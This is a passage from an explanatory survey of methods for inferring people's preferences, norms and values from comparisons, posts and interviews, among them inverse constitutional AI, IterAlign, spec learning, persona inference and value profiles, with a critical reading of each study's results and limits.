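| Qwen2.5 72B | 24% | 24% |
| Average | 33% | 46% |

The hint more than doubled Gemini's score without naming the norm. This suggests that Gemini could recognise the pattern but often didn't follow it in its own replies. In other tests, prompting models to find similar earlier messages and imitate the replies could bring scores close to the maximum.

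The low scores without a hint are partly due to how the researchers chose the chats. They kept only those where an earlier Gemini model broke the norm when it hadn't seen the demonstrations, so the test favours norms that go against a model's defaults. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models predict society's norms more accurately than individual people do. That knowledge could make a model less accurate in a group with unusual norms.

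Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the replies, including its own. Human checkers agreed with its verdicts 85% of the time, and using Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge produced broadly the same pattern of results. The chats were synthetic, and each tested only one norm. Winiarek and colleagues also warn that assistants that get better at inferring norms could copy a group's harmful behaviour. If members of a chat mock a colleague, for example, an assistant should recognise the pattern without joining in.

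An assistant can't learn which of a group's habits are norms by copying what members do. If everyone in an office drinks coffee but nobody minds a newcomer drinking tea, drinking coffee is only a habit. *SCENE* (2026), a related test, therefore lets the model make mistakes and see how the group reacts. *Reading the Room* (2026) prompts a model to write down what each member seems to believe the norm is, and whether that member is teaching or enforcing it. Such a record could show that two of a group's ten members follow a different norm, which Social Contract AI's single policy would leave out.

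## How can written principles be recovered from records of what people chose?

Developers collect large sets of comparisons to train reward models and rank chatbots. Each record contains a request and two answers, and shows which one somebody chose, but it usually leaves out the reason. A reward model trained on these records can predict future choices, but it doesn't give reasons for them either.

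Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, set out to recover the reasons in writing. Where constitutional AI uses written principles to judge answers, the inverse problem starts with the judgements and looks for principles that would produce them:

Find the constitution *c* that maximises agreement(*p*, *M*(*c*)), where *c* has at most *n* principles.

Here *p* is the list of recorded choices, and *M*(*c*) is the list of choices that a language model *M* makes when its prompt contains *c*. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two lists match. The limit *n* keeps the constitution short enough to read and stops it from having a separate rule for every comparison.

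### From comparisons to principles

The method has five steps:

1. **Generate.** Show a language model one comparison at a time and ask for principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. **Cluster.** Group principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. **Sample.** Keep one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. **Test.** For every comparison, ask the model which answer each principle favours, or whether the principle doesn't apply.
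5. **Filter.** Drop principles that don't help, or that apply to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. Rank the others by right answers minus wrong ones, and keep the top *n* (five in most of the experiments).

Step 1 normally uses two prompts, because a single prompt rarely produced principles about both good and bad qualities. One of the two tells the model that the person was looking for bad answers.

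Suppose someone has made three choices, and step 1 has produced two candidate principles.

| Question | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | "Select the shorter answer" | "Select the answer with numbered steps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I descale a kettle? | Four short numbered steps | A long paragraph on limescale | Right | Right |
| Which bus goes to the museum? | "The 14" | Three routes, compared at length | Right | Doesn't apply |
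| How do I poach an egg? | Six numbered steps | "Simmer it for three minutes" | Wrong | Right |
| Right minus wrong | | | 1 | 2 |

If *n* is 1, the method keeps only the principle about numbered steps, which doesn't cover the bus, so the model has to use its own default preferences there. If *n* is 2, the method keeps both principles, and they conflict over the egg. The method scores each principle separately, but the objective applies to the whole list, so two high-ranking principles may work badly together.

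A third principle, "select the answer that gives just enough detail", would fit all three choices, but that is partly because it leaves the model to interpret "enough".

### How well the principles reproduce the choices

Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on three artificial sets of 30 comparisons. In the first set, the choices followed arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry. In the second, the preferred answers were truthful, helpful and polite, and in the third those choices were reversed. They then used AlpacaEval, which has 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. Using the majority's choices, they derived a constitution from 65 comparisons and tested it on 65 others. They also repeated this with every choice reversed.

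| Choices to reproduce | Model | No constitution | With a constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes | GPT-3.5 | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 92% |
| The same, reversed | GPT-3.5 | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |

The constitution helped a great deal when the choices went against the model's defaults. On the ordinary human choices in AlpacaEval, it made GPT-4o slightly worse. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model relies on the short list and makes less use of the more detailed information it already has about what people like.

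The result for the reversed choices is also weaker than it looks, because taking the opposite of GPT-4o's usual choice scores 72%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can bring out an "opposite persona" that reverses the model's usual choices even on comparisons the principles don't cover. If so, the five principles may account for fewer of the choices than the score suggests.

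A baseline reward model, a small one fine-tuned on the same AlpacaEval comparisons, scored 69% on the ordinary choices, about the same as the constitution, but only 38% on the reversed ones. A few dozen examples were not enough to overcome its earlier training.

When Findeis and colleagues skipped the testing in steps 4 and 5 and chose principles at random from the clusters, agreement on the reversed AlpacaEval choices fell from 66% to 41%. Like CIPHER's first guesses about edits, a model's explanation of a choice can sound plausible but predict badly.

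How well a constitution works also depends on which model applies it. The best one that GPT-4o wrote for the reversed choices gave 70% agreement when GPT-4o applied it, but 59% with Claude 3 Opus and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. Without it, the two Claude models scored 24% and 37%, so a good deal of its content carried over. GPT-3.5 could hardly use GPT-4o's constitutions for these choices and reached only 39%. These models are all old, and stronger ones may follow unusual principles better.

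The evidence on individuals is thin. Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions for two visitors to Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a public website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. One visitor had made 12 choices and the other 9. Averaged over six runs, agreement with the first visitor's choices rose from 83% to 93%, or about one more choice out of 12. For the second, it rose from 89% to 94%, or about half a choice out of 9. The researchers tested each constitution on the same choices it came from, and with so few choices, some principles will fit by luck. If a hundred unrelated principles each favoured an answer at random in every comparison, about two would match at least eight choices out of nine.

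They also looked at groups in PRISM, a collection of conversations with people from many countries. People born in one region liked the model Mistral 7B more than others did. A constitution derived from 30 comparisons in which these people had chosen Mistral's answer raised agreement from 58% to 77%, and suggested that they preferred concise answers. But because Mistral had written the winning answer every time, the principles may describe how Mistral writes rather than why these people chose it.

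### Several constitutions can fit the same choices

Findeis and colleagues caution that more than one constitution can usually reproduce the same choices, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. The reader who always chose short summaries with bullet points presented the same problem, but principles in ordinary language offer many more possible explanations. In six runs on different samples of the AlpacaEval data, three produced principles that favoured wordy or redundant answers, while one constitution included a principle that favoured concise ones.

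The model that applies the constitution adds another source of ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerned pairs of a reward function and a planner, and here the pair is a constitution and the model that applies it. A model can make the same choices under two different constitutions, and another model may choose differently under either one. So "prefers polite answers" describes the person only if the model uses "polite" in roughly the same sense as the person does.

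A principle can fit people's choices without anyone having used it. Findeis and colleagues worry especially about explanations of demographic groups' choices, because someone could pick whichever well-fitting principle supports a prejudice. A harmful principle that fits is still worth knowing about for a developer checking data, whatever the voters had in mind, because a reward model trained on the same data may learn it. But a constitution with no harmful principles doesn't show that the data are free of them.

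Choosing between two constitutions requires a comparison on which they disagree, as with the reader's fourth summary. In the kettle example, someone could compare a short prose answer with a long numbered one. Even a constitution that passes such tests describes only the recorded choices. Passing doesn't show that a system given the constitution will follow it.

### Principles from a model's failures

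Not every method that discovers principles starts from people's choices. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *IterAlign*, derived them from a model's bad answers, using a loop with five steps:

1. Give the model prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, a practice called red teaming.
2. Have GPT-3.5 pick out the bad answers.
3. Have GPT-4 propose principles that those answers break.
4. Have the original model revise its answers using the principles.
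5. Fine-tune it on the revised answers, then go on to the next batch of prompts.

The early principles were broad. For Vicuna 7B, a small open model, they included not supporting "any form of violence, harm, or cruelty towards others". By iteration 78, they included checking arithmetic. Some entries weren't principles. One for the 13-billion-parameter version began with a comment that a message was neutral and contained nothing harmful.

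On a benchmark of paired answers, Vicuna 7B got eight more harmlessness questions right, raising its score from 79% to 93%. Llama 2 7B's harmlessness score rose from 62% to 78%, but its helpfulness score fell from 68% to 64%. Gains were smaller for most of the 13-billion-parameter models. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also had people rate answers to questions that invite common falsehoods. The share rated satisfactory rose from 28% to 56% for the chat version of Llama 2 13B, but only from 7.5% to 10% for the basic version.

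Chen and colleagues also claim that the method can beat training on human feedback, but one of the figures supporting this is probably a misprint. They give Llama 2 7B an overall score of 81% after one version of the training, against 78% for Meta's chat model, which was trained on over a million human annotations. But 81% is also the score for the miscellaneous category, and none of the other three categories reached 70%. The four category scores imply an overall score of about 69%.

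IterAlign uses GPT-4 to write a constitution and GPT-3.5 to identify answers that break it, so it needs no human comparisons. Chen and colleagues present this as a way to avoid the biases of whoever writes a constitution, but the principles still depend on how OpenAI trained those two models and on which harms the red-teaming prompts covered. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model is unlikely to be much safer than the stronger model that guides it. The method can repair a weak model, but it doesn't infer what any particular users want.

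### Finding the differences first

If both answers are always polite, comparing them can't reveal whether people care about politeness. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates measurable preferences, which concern how the paired answers differ, from expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict people's choices.

Their method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two answers differ, but people can't read it. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, makes it readable by learning to rebuild each difference from a limited set of features, using only a few at a time. The method used 32 features for each dataset, and about four were active in a typical pair.

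A language model then looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop any feature whose description doesn't match the feature's values.

People's choices come in only at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

*P*(first answer chosen) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[*a* + *b* × *z* + *g* × *l*]))

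Here *z* is how much more of the feature the first answer has, and *l* is how much longer it is. The regression finds the values of *a*, *b* and *g* that best fit the choices. It has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, but uses visible differences between the answers in place of the unknown difference in utility. Including length prevents a feature from appearing to influence choices merely because it is common in long answers.

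Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets: LMArena, PRISM, votes on Reddit comments, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They removed questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the effects they found, as percentage-point changes in an answer's chance of winning.

| Dataset | Feature that people favoured | Feature that people disfavoured |
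|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps, not advice on mindset (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice, not clarifying questions (+7) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14) |

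Some of these preferences conflict. Voters on LMArena tended to reject refusals, often in favour of an answer with toxic content, while HH-RLHF annotators tended to prefer refusals of violent or illegal requests. Developers often mix such datasets, and a single reward model trained on the mixture has to average over the conflicting preferences.

The result on sustainability correctly describes people's choices but can mislead readers about the reasons for them. Hostility to environmental causes seems an unlikely reason, since 75% of the people who made the choices described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the request. The choices therefore fit both "avoid mentioning sustainability" and "stay on topic", but these principles would call for opposite responses to a question about solar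 panels.

The features captured about two-thirds of what a fine-tuned reward model could predict beyond chance. When people had written down a reason for their choice, it matched at least one active feature in 60% of comparisons, against 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. This supports the feature descriptions only modestly, because people's stated reasons may not be their real ones.

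Movva and colleagues then used the finding about refusals to change the data, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons where that feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe answer in 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would score 25%. Trained on the changed data, it scored 46.2%, and its other scores didn't change significantly. The "+37%" in the abstract of *What's In My Human Feedback?* is this gain of 37 percentage points. The reward model was still wrong on more than half of the safety questions, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot with it.

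This experiment is a practical argument for readable preferences, because the developers could find a pattern they objected to and remove it. It also shows that recovering a preference is different from endorsing it, since the researchers overruled answers the voters really had chosen.

Movva and colleagues compared their method with inverse constitutional AI, taking ten principles from each method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 principles from each, 43 of theirs and 28 of inverse constitutional AI's were statistically significant predictors of choices. Inverse constitutional AI missed the preference against refusals. The test somewhat favours Movva and colleagues' method because it resembles the regression they used to pick their features. When they put both sets of principles into one regression, 34 of theirs and 21 of the others remained significant, so each method had found things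 that the other missed.

### Turning comparisons into a prompt

In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) use recovered principles to guide a model without changing its parameters. Their method takes a brief instruction from the user and about 20 comparisons. It follows much the same steps as inverse constitutional AI, then has a language model combine the surviving principles into a system prompt of 150 to 300 words, which goes in front of every request.

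They compared this prompt with DPO trained on 1,000 comparisons, or 900 for the smallest dataset. Both started from the model Qwen 2.5 32B. Another language model, GLM-5.1, judged pairs of answers to up to 100 new requests per dataset. Each figure is how often GLM-5.1 preferred the first option to the second.

| Dataset | Prompt over unmodified model | DPO over unmodified model | Prompt over DPO |
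|---|---|---|---|
| Technical questions (Stack Exchange) | 66% | 71% | 83% |
| Code, against versions with planted bugs | 71% | 67% | 82% |
| Not asserting falsehoods | 64% | 61% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 78% | 79% | 75% |
| Secure code | 73% | 68% | 73% |
| Therapists' replies | 84% | 81% | 71% |
| General helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 55% | 70% | 58% |
| Average | 70% | 71% | 75% |

The prompt clearly beat DPO on six datasets. On general helpfulness, its lead was small enough to be due to chance, and DPO improved on the unmodified model while the prompt hardly did. When Krishnan and colleagues used a different judge on this dataset, the prompt won only 29% of the time. They conclude that the method works when a few rules can capture the preference. The helpfulness data cover requests of every kind, so one paragraph can't describe what people want from all of them.

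The other results look less decisive when the prompt and DPO are each compared with the unmodified model. The prompt won 70% of these comparisons and DPO won 71%. On Stack Exchange, DPO beat the unmodified model more often than the prompt did, yet lost to the prompt 83% of the time. An inconsistent judge may be part of the explanation. On 13% to 25% of requests, its three verdicts were circular (A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A), and random guessing would produce this pattern 25% of the time.

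GLM-5.1 judged the answers, with no human judges, and it gave no usable verdict on about 70% of the therapy pairs. In small checks, its verdicts matched the recorded choices 60% to 75% of the time. An answer could therefore win by having features GLM-5.1 favoured without being closer to what the dataset's choices favoured. Krishnan and colleagues also tested only one way of training with DPO. For each dataset, they picked the best of three principle-writing models after seeing the results, though the three models' averages differed little.

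A more direct check tested whether the principles helped a judge predict recorded choices that the method hadn't used. Across five datasets, accuracy rose from 77% without the principles to 81% with them. Most of the gain came from secure code, where accuracy rose from 45% to 67%, but it fell slightly on two datasets. The check didn't cover general helpfulness.

Some principles also reflect how the data were made. The prompt for code requires keywords, comparison operators and Boolean values to be free of typos. This makes sense when the rejected answers contain planted bugs, but few programmers would call it a top priority.

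Wording also made a large difference. With one set of models and a Gemma model as judge, prompts written as a flowing description of an expert beat DPO 70% of the time, on average across five datasets. Numbered lists made from the same principles beat it only 47% of the time. Numbered lists are probably easier for users to check and edit, so the most readable version of a preference may not work best.

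### How many comparisons are enough?

The methods differ greatly in how much evidence they used.

| Method | Evidence used in the experiments | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse constitutional AI | 9 to 1,000 comparisons | A short list of principles |
| IterAlign | No comparisons, but 200 to about 39,000 red-teaming examples | Principles and a retrained model |
| *What's In My Human Feedback?* | Whole datasets, with thousands of comparisons or more | Described features and the size of their effects |
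| Spec learning | 20 comparisons and a brief instruction | A system prompt |
| DPO, as tested against spec learning | 900 or 1,000 comparisons | Changed parameters |

Extra comparisons didn't reliably improve spec learning. With the Gemma judge, spec learning's average win rate over DPO was 64% with 10 comparisons, 65% with 20 and 62% with 50. Results on single datasets varied much more. On the test of not asserting falsehoods, the win rate was 93% with 20 comparisons and 27% with 30.

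Twenty comparisons can reveal a strong, common preference but not a weak or rare one. In more than 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, Findeis and colleagues found that the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy" matched 57% of the choices to which it applied. Such a principle would typically match 11 or 12 choices in a sample of 20, and random guessing would match 11 or more 41% of the time. In PRISM, people favoured answers that gave substantive information about abortion, but only 4% of the comparisons involved that difference. A random sample of 20 would contain no example of it 44% of the time.

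One way around this is to learn from many people which features matter, then learn how much each new person cares about them. Movva and colleagues tried this on Community Alignment, where people varied most in whether they preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Starting from the average preference, the researchers adjusted the weight on this one feature using 1 to 16 of a person's conversations. This improved predictions of that person's other choices by up to 1.1%, a small gain from changing a single readable number. They did not adjust the weights on political features, so that a model could adapt to someone's taste in formatting without also learning to tell them what they already believe.

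## Can a model infer a person's character and values?

Calling someone methodical goes further beyond the evidence than saying that they prefer numbered steps. It is also harder to check, because nobody has a list of the right answers about a real person's character. Literary experts have written something close to such a list for characters in novels.

### Characters in novels

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling*, had models profile the main characters of 126 novels. They chose books from 2022 and 2023, which were less likely to be in the models' training data. Each profile had four parts: attributes (such as background, skills and aims), relationships, events and personality. They compared the profiles with experts' analyses from SuperSummary, a study-guide website, which GPT-4 had rearranged into the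 same four parts.

At the time, few models could read a whole novel at once, so the models tested either summarised it in pieces and merged the summaries, or read it in order and kept updating one profile. Llama 3 70B rated how well each profile matched the expert's on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo did best, averaging 3.7 when it merged summaries. It scored 4.2 on personality and 3.4 on events.

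A second test measured whether the profiles helped explain what characters did. It had 445 multiple-choice questions about motives, each with four options, so guessing would score 25%. One asks why Nora, a literary agent, parts from Charlie at the end of the summer, and the options include a fear that long-distance relationships are doomed and a need to focus on her own growth.

| Who answered | Profile provided | Correct |
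|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 41% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Model's profile, personality only | 43% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Model's profile without events | 49% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Model's profile without personality | 57% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Model's full profile | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Expert's profile | 63% |
| Two people | Expert's profile | 73% |

Models described personality better than any other part of the profile, but it hardly helped. On its own it raised the score by two points, and removing it from the full profile lowered the score by less than one. Knowing what the character had done helped much more. The test may exaggerate this difference, because GPT-4 wrote the questions from chapter summaries. A question about how Nora would behave in a new situation might depend more on her personality. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of replacing the record of what someone has done with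 a few adjectives.

The models also made mistakes about character. Ava, a woman in the novels, deceives people by seeming vulnerable, but the model's profile called her empathetic. In *The Housemaid's Secret*, a model missed a plot twist and got the events wrong. Real users also choose how to present themselves, and a model that takes the presentation at face value will misjudge them too.

These models are now old. On the same motive test, *HumanLLM* (2026) reports 62% for GPT-5 and 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded. Scores depend on which profile the model receives, so these can be compared only roughly with the 2024 results, but there doesn't appear to have been a large improvement. *Guess What I am Thinking* (2025) had models write characters' unspoken thoughts, which they did only moderately well. The best method retrieved the character's relevant memories, which fits the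 finding that events matter most.

### A layered profile of a user

A novel gives a reader perhaps 100,000 words about its characters, often including their thoughts. A system that serves a new user may have a dozen short posts. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Persona-DB*, organise such a record into four layers:

1. **History.** The user's posts, unchanged.
2. **Distilled persona.** Facts and opinions drawn from the posts, such as criticism of a cut in spending on community services.
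3. **Induced persona.** Broader statements inferred from the first two layers, such as a concern for social justice.
4. **Cache.** Entries under fixed headings, which make it easy to compare one user with another.

The system uses the fourth layer to find similar users. To predict how someone will react to a news headline, it retrieves the most relevant statements from that person's record and from the similar users' records. In the main tests it retrieved 40 statements, a quarter of them from similar users.

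Sun and colleagues tested this on real replies to headlines on Twitter. GPT-3.5 predicted whether each reply would be positive, negative or neutral, and how intense it would be. The next table covers the 100 users with the shortest histories, who averaged about 14 interactions each.

| What GPT-3.5 saw | Correct sentiment | Correlation with real intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 68% | 0.42 |
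| Summary of the history | 70% | 0.45 |
| Persona-DB without other users | 74% | 0.53 |
| Persona-DB | 78% | 0.57 |

The sample is small. The percentages are consistent with a total of 103 predictions, of which Persona-DB would have got 80 right and the summary 72. But Persona-DB also did better on the full test set of over a thousand replies (63% against 60%) and on the 300 users with the longest histories (66% against 61%).

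In one Persona-DB example, the model had to predict a user's reply to the headline that Justin Gatlin had beaten Usain Bolt. The user's posts contained little about athletics, and from them alone the model predicted a neutral reply. It correctly predicted a positive one when the prompt included statements from similar users, who had wished sports teams and players well. This is reasonable for prediction, but a description of the user shouldn't include a fondness for sport inferred from other people's posts. Persona-DB's prompt does at least label the borrowed material and include an instruction to treat it cautiously.

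The model's extractions from the user's own statements weren't fully reliable either. Three graduate students checked 50 of them and rated their accuracy 3.9 out of 5 on average. The prompt may be part of the problem, because it instructs the model to fill in every heading "completely and comprehensively", including ideology and moral values. It allows the answer "None", but requiring a long form to be filled in from 14 short posts still encourages guessing.

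### Who would prefer the rejected answer?

In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) infer personas from a single comparison using abduction, which means reasoning from an outcome to a hidden circumstance that would explain it. Given a request, a chosen answer and a rejected one, a model describes a persona who would prefer the chosen answer, then does the same for the rejected answer.

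Suppose someone asks what to eat tonight and prefers the answer "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". Balepur and colleagues point out that this person may like vegetarian food, enthusiasm or brevity. The method only needs to describe a believable person who would make that choice, which is much easier than describing the actual person.

The models did the easier task well. GPT-4o judged whether a person with the persona would prefer the intended answer, and it agreed for 91% of Llama 3.1 405B's personas. Accuracy was only about six points lower for rejected answers than for chosen ones. Three doctoral students then rated 80 personas from two of the models. They found the personas from both chosen and rejected answers plausible, but expected those from rejected answers to fit somewhat fewer people. So a rejected answer often suits a minority, but in a dataset that records only the winner, it just counts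 as worse.

The evidence doesn't fully support the personas, though. Each has the form "The user is [attribute] and prefers [explanation]", and the attribute is harder to justify than the preference. One mnemonic for "zephyr" compares the word to "sea-fear" and describes a breeze that calms frightened sailors. A model inferred from a preference for that mnemonic that the user "is a romantic thinker and prefers poetic, emotive associations". The preference for poetic associations is a fair guess, but one choice about one word is weak evidence of the user's character.

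Balepur and colleagues next used the personas for training, as Tang and colleagues did with personas of famous people. They added each chosen answer's persona to the request and trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. The comparison model was trained with DPO without personas, but both models received a persona during testing.

Another model, Prometheus, judged which answer suited the persona better and which was better in general. On each of these two questions, the persona-trained model's score was the share of decided comparisons it won, rescaled so that 0 means it won half and 100 means it won all of them. The two scores averaged about 13 for personas from chosen answers and 23 for those from rejected answers, which suggests that ordinary training serves people with less common preferences worst.

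The averages make that pattern look more general than it is. The difference came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations, where the figures were 6 and 32. They were 17 and 20 on advice questions, and the order reversed on mnemonics, at 21 and 13. Prometheus's verdicts about fit to the persona matched those of two of the researchers only 62% of the time, while a random choice among win, loss and tie would match about a third of the time.

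In a better check, eight students wrote 144 personas of their own and rated the answers. On the advice questions, they found the persona-trained model's answers significantly better suited to them, and no worse at answering the question. On the HH-RLHF questions the gain was minor. This is good evidence that a model can learn from invented personas to follow real ones. It doesn't show that a model can infer a real person's character, because the students supplied the descriptions. The trained model also followed personas too readily, giving biased or inaccurate answers if the persona called for them.

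### Values from an interview

A system can help people put their values into words instead of inferring them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman do this with a chatbot in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They object to methods that treat people as black boxes and work out their wishes from behaviour, partly because nobody can inspect the result.

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that matters to them for its own sake. Suppose you are picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend. You want it to be open, and you want it to be quiet enough for a close conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because being open matters only as a means to the meal.

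People asked about their values often reply with a slogan or a single word, so the GPT-4-based chatbot asks what they pay attention to when they choose. It may also ask for a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire for it. It then writes a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of what the person attends to, which the person edits until they are satisfied. Two people who both say they value honesty may end up with different cards if one attends to the limits of the evidence for a claim and the other to whether their words feel true to who they are.

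The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each picked one of three situations, such as how a chatbot should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Of the participants, 97% arrived at a card, and 89% said they felt well represented by the process. People whose first message was highly ideological, such as "Abortion is murder", were as likely as anyone to feel that their values had come across. A typical session took 15 minutes.

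Participants also read short stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. Their answers linked 85 values into a "moral graph" of which values people consider wiser in a given context. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could have swayed participants.

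Feeling well represented matters because people should have a say in how a system describes them. But the study didn't test whether the cards predict how participants behave. Someone can sincerely endorse a card about patience and still shout at their children. GPT-4 also supplied much of the wording, and people may accept a well-written description of themselves that they wouldn't have given unprompted.

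### Values from ratings

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a written description of a person's values can predict their ratings. One model takes some of the person's ratings, such as which comments they found toxic, and writes a "value profile" to explain them. A second model is given only that profile and predicts the person's other ratings. The profiles include entries such as "High tolerance for offensive language" and "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade".

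To find out how much of the useful information survives in the text, Sorensen and colleagues measure the second model's loss:

loss = average of −log(the probability the model gave to the person's actual rating)

A lower loss means better predictions. They train the second model separately with no information about the person, with the profile, and with the original ratings. The share of information that the profile keeps is then:

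(loss with no information − loss with the profile) ÷ (loss with no information − loss with the ratings)

If the loss were 1.00 with no information, 0.86 with the profile and 0.80 with the ratings, the profile would keep 0.14 ÷ 0.20, or 70%, of the reduction in loss that the ratings give. The actual figure was above 70% on all four large datasets. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the best profiles, and smaller models wrote less informative ones. In one of the four datasets, each "rater" was a single value, right or duty treated as if it were a person.

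The text also changed the predictions in ways that made sense. On whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, a profile that put the collective good first led to a 94% probability of "immoral", and one that put individual liberty first led to a 92% probability of "moral". Gemini correctly matched pairs of profiles to pairs of predictions like these 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile. On an opinion survey and a dataset of toxicity ratings, eight shared profiles predicted responses about as well as individual profiles did. So for these tasks, a profile mostly records which of a few types someone belongs to. The shared profiles kept much less of the information on the other two large datasets, on hate speech and moral judgements.

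The tests also covered only predictions of more ratings of the same kind. "High tolerance for offensive language" is close to a summary of how someone rates offensive comments, so it unsurprisingly predicts how they will rate the next one. The tests didn't address whether it also predicts how they treat their colleagues.

Sorensen and colleagues call the profiles guesses because, as with constitutions, more than one could fit the same ratings. They suggest letting people edit their profiles, and compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and particular judgements until they fit together. An edited profile would have some of the advantages of a values card, but Sorensen and colleagues haven't tested whether people recognise themselves in their inferred profiles.

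### Filling the gaps with stereotypes

A model with little evidence about a person has to rely on its prior, which can come from what it has learned about groups. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) sorts models' statements about users into four kinds.

| Kind | What the model wrote | What the user had revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Enjoys rock climbing | Went climbing at the weekend and loved it |
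| Reasonable inference | Might be a night owl | Watched a series all night |
| Stereotype | Has a modern, functional apartment | Is a software engineer |
| Fabricated | Wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure | Climbs and has a cat |

Some of the test's invented users don't fit stereotypes. Derek is a kindergarten teacher who is pleased that a pupil has learned to tie their shoes, and he has just knitted his girlfriend a scarf. He has also lifted 500 pounds and listens to death metal. A model given only the details about the shoes and the scarf could easily infer that he is a gentle man with quiet tastes, and then suggest a concert he wouldn't like.

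A model can make such assumptions without stating them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) compared neutral conversations with ones that contained stereotypes about a demographic group. Users never mentioned their own group in either kind. The study used a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activity. For a Llama model, the probe never classified the user as Asian after neutral conversations, but it did so 24.6% of the time after conversations with stereotypes. Stereotypes significantly affected the internal representations of all the models tested, and for some models and groups they also affected answers to indirect questions about the user.

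Guesses like these probably make predictions little more accurate. In Sorensen and colleagues' tests, people's real demographic details improved predictions only slightly on most datasets, and a model's guess at those details is unlikely to do better. The opinion survey was an exception, because political affiliation predicts political opinions well. A system that guesses someone's politics wrong will therefore also get many of their opinions wrong.

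Balepur and colleagues tried to limit stereotyping by having the model infer broad traits and interests and leave out protected attributes such as race. Leaving them out prevents some harm, but if the model has already formed an assumption about the user, the user can't see or correct it. A profile that gave the evidence for each statement would at least let Derek distinguish what he had told the system from its assumptions about kindergarten teachers.

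## When should an assistant ask instead of guessing?

An assistant that doesn't know what music Derek likes can guess from his job, or it can ask him. Asking is worthwhile when the expected improvement from his answer exceeds the cost of the question:

Σ *P*(*r*) × max *U*(*A* | *r*) − max *U*(*A*) > cost

Here *r* is a possible answer and *P*(*r*) is its probability. *U*(*A*) is the expected utility of action *A* given what the assistant already knows, and *U*(*A* | *r*) is its expected utility after the person answers *r*. Each "max" picks the best action, so the left side is how much better the assistant expects to do if it asks. The cost is the person's time and attention, measured on the same scale.

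### Two questions about summaries

A related quantity, expected information gain, measures how much a question should reduce uncertainty about the preference. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*S*) × log₂ *P*(*S*)

Entropy is 0 when one preference is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking it minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

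After the reader's first three choices of summary, "likes short" and "likes bullets" each had a probability of 0.46 and "indifferent" had 0.08, which gives an entropy of 1.33 bits. The assistant could ask the reader to choose between a short bulleted summary and a long one without bullets, which varies both features together. Or it could separate the features by offering a short summary without bullets and a long one with bullets.

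| | Both features together | Features separated |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the short one, if the reader likes short summaries | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The same, if the reader likes bullets | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| The same, if the reader is indifferent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected information gain | 0.05 bits | 0.43 bits |

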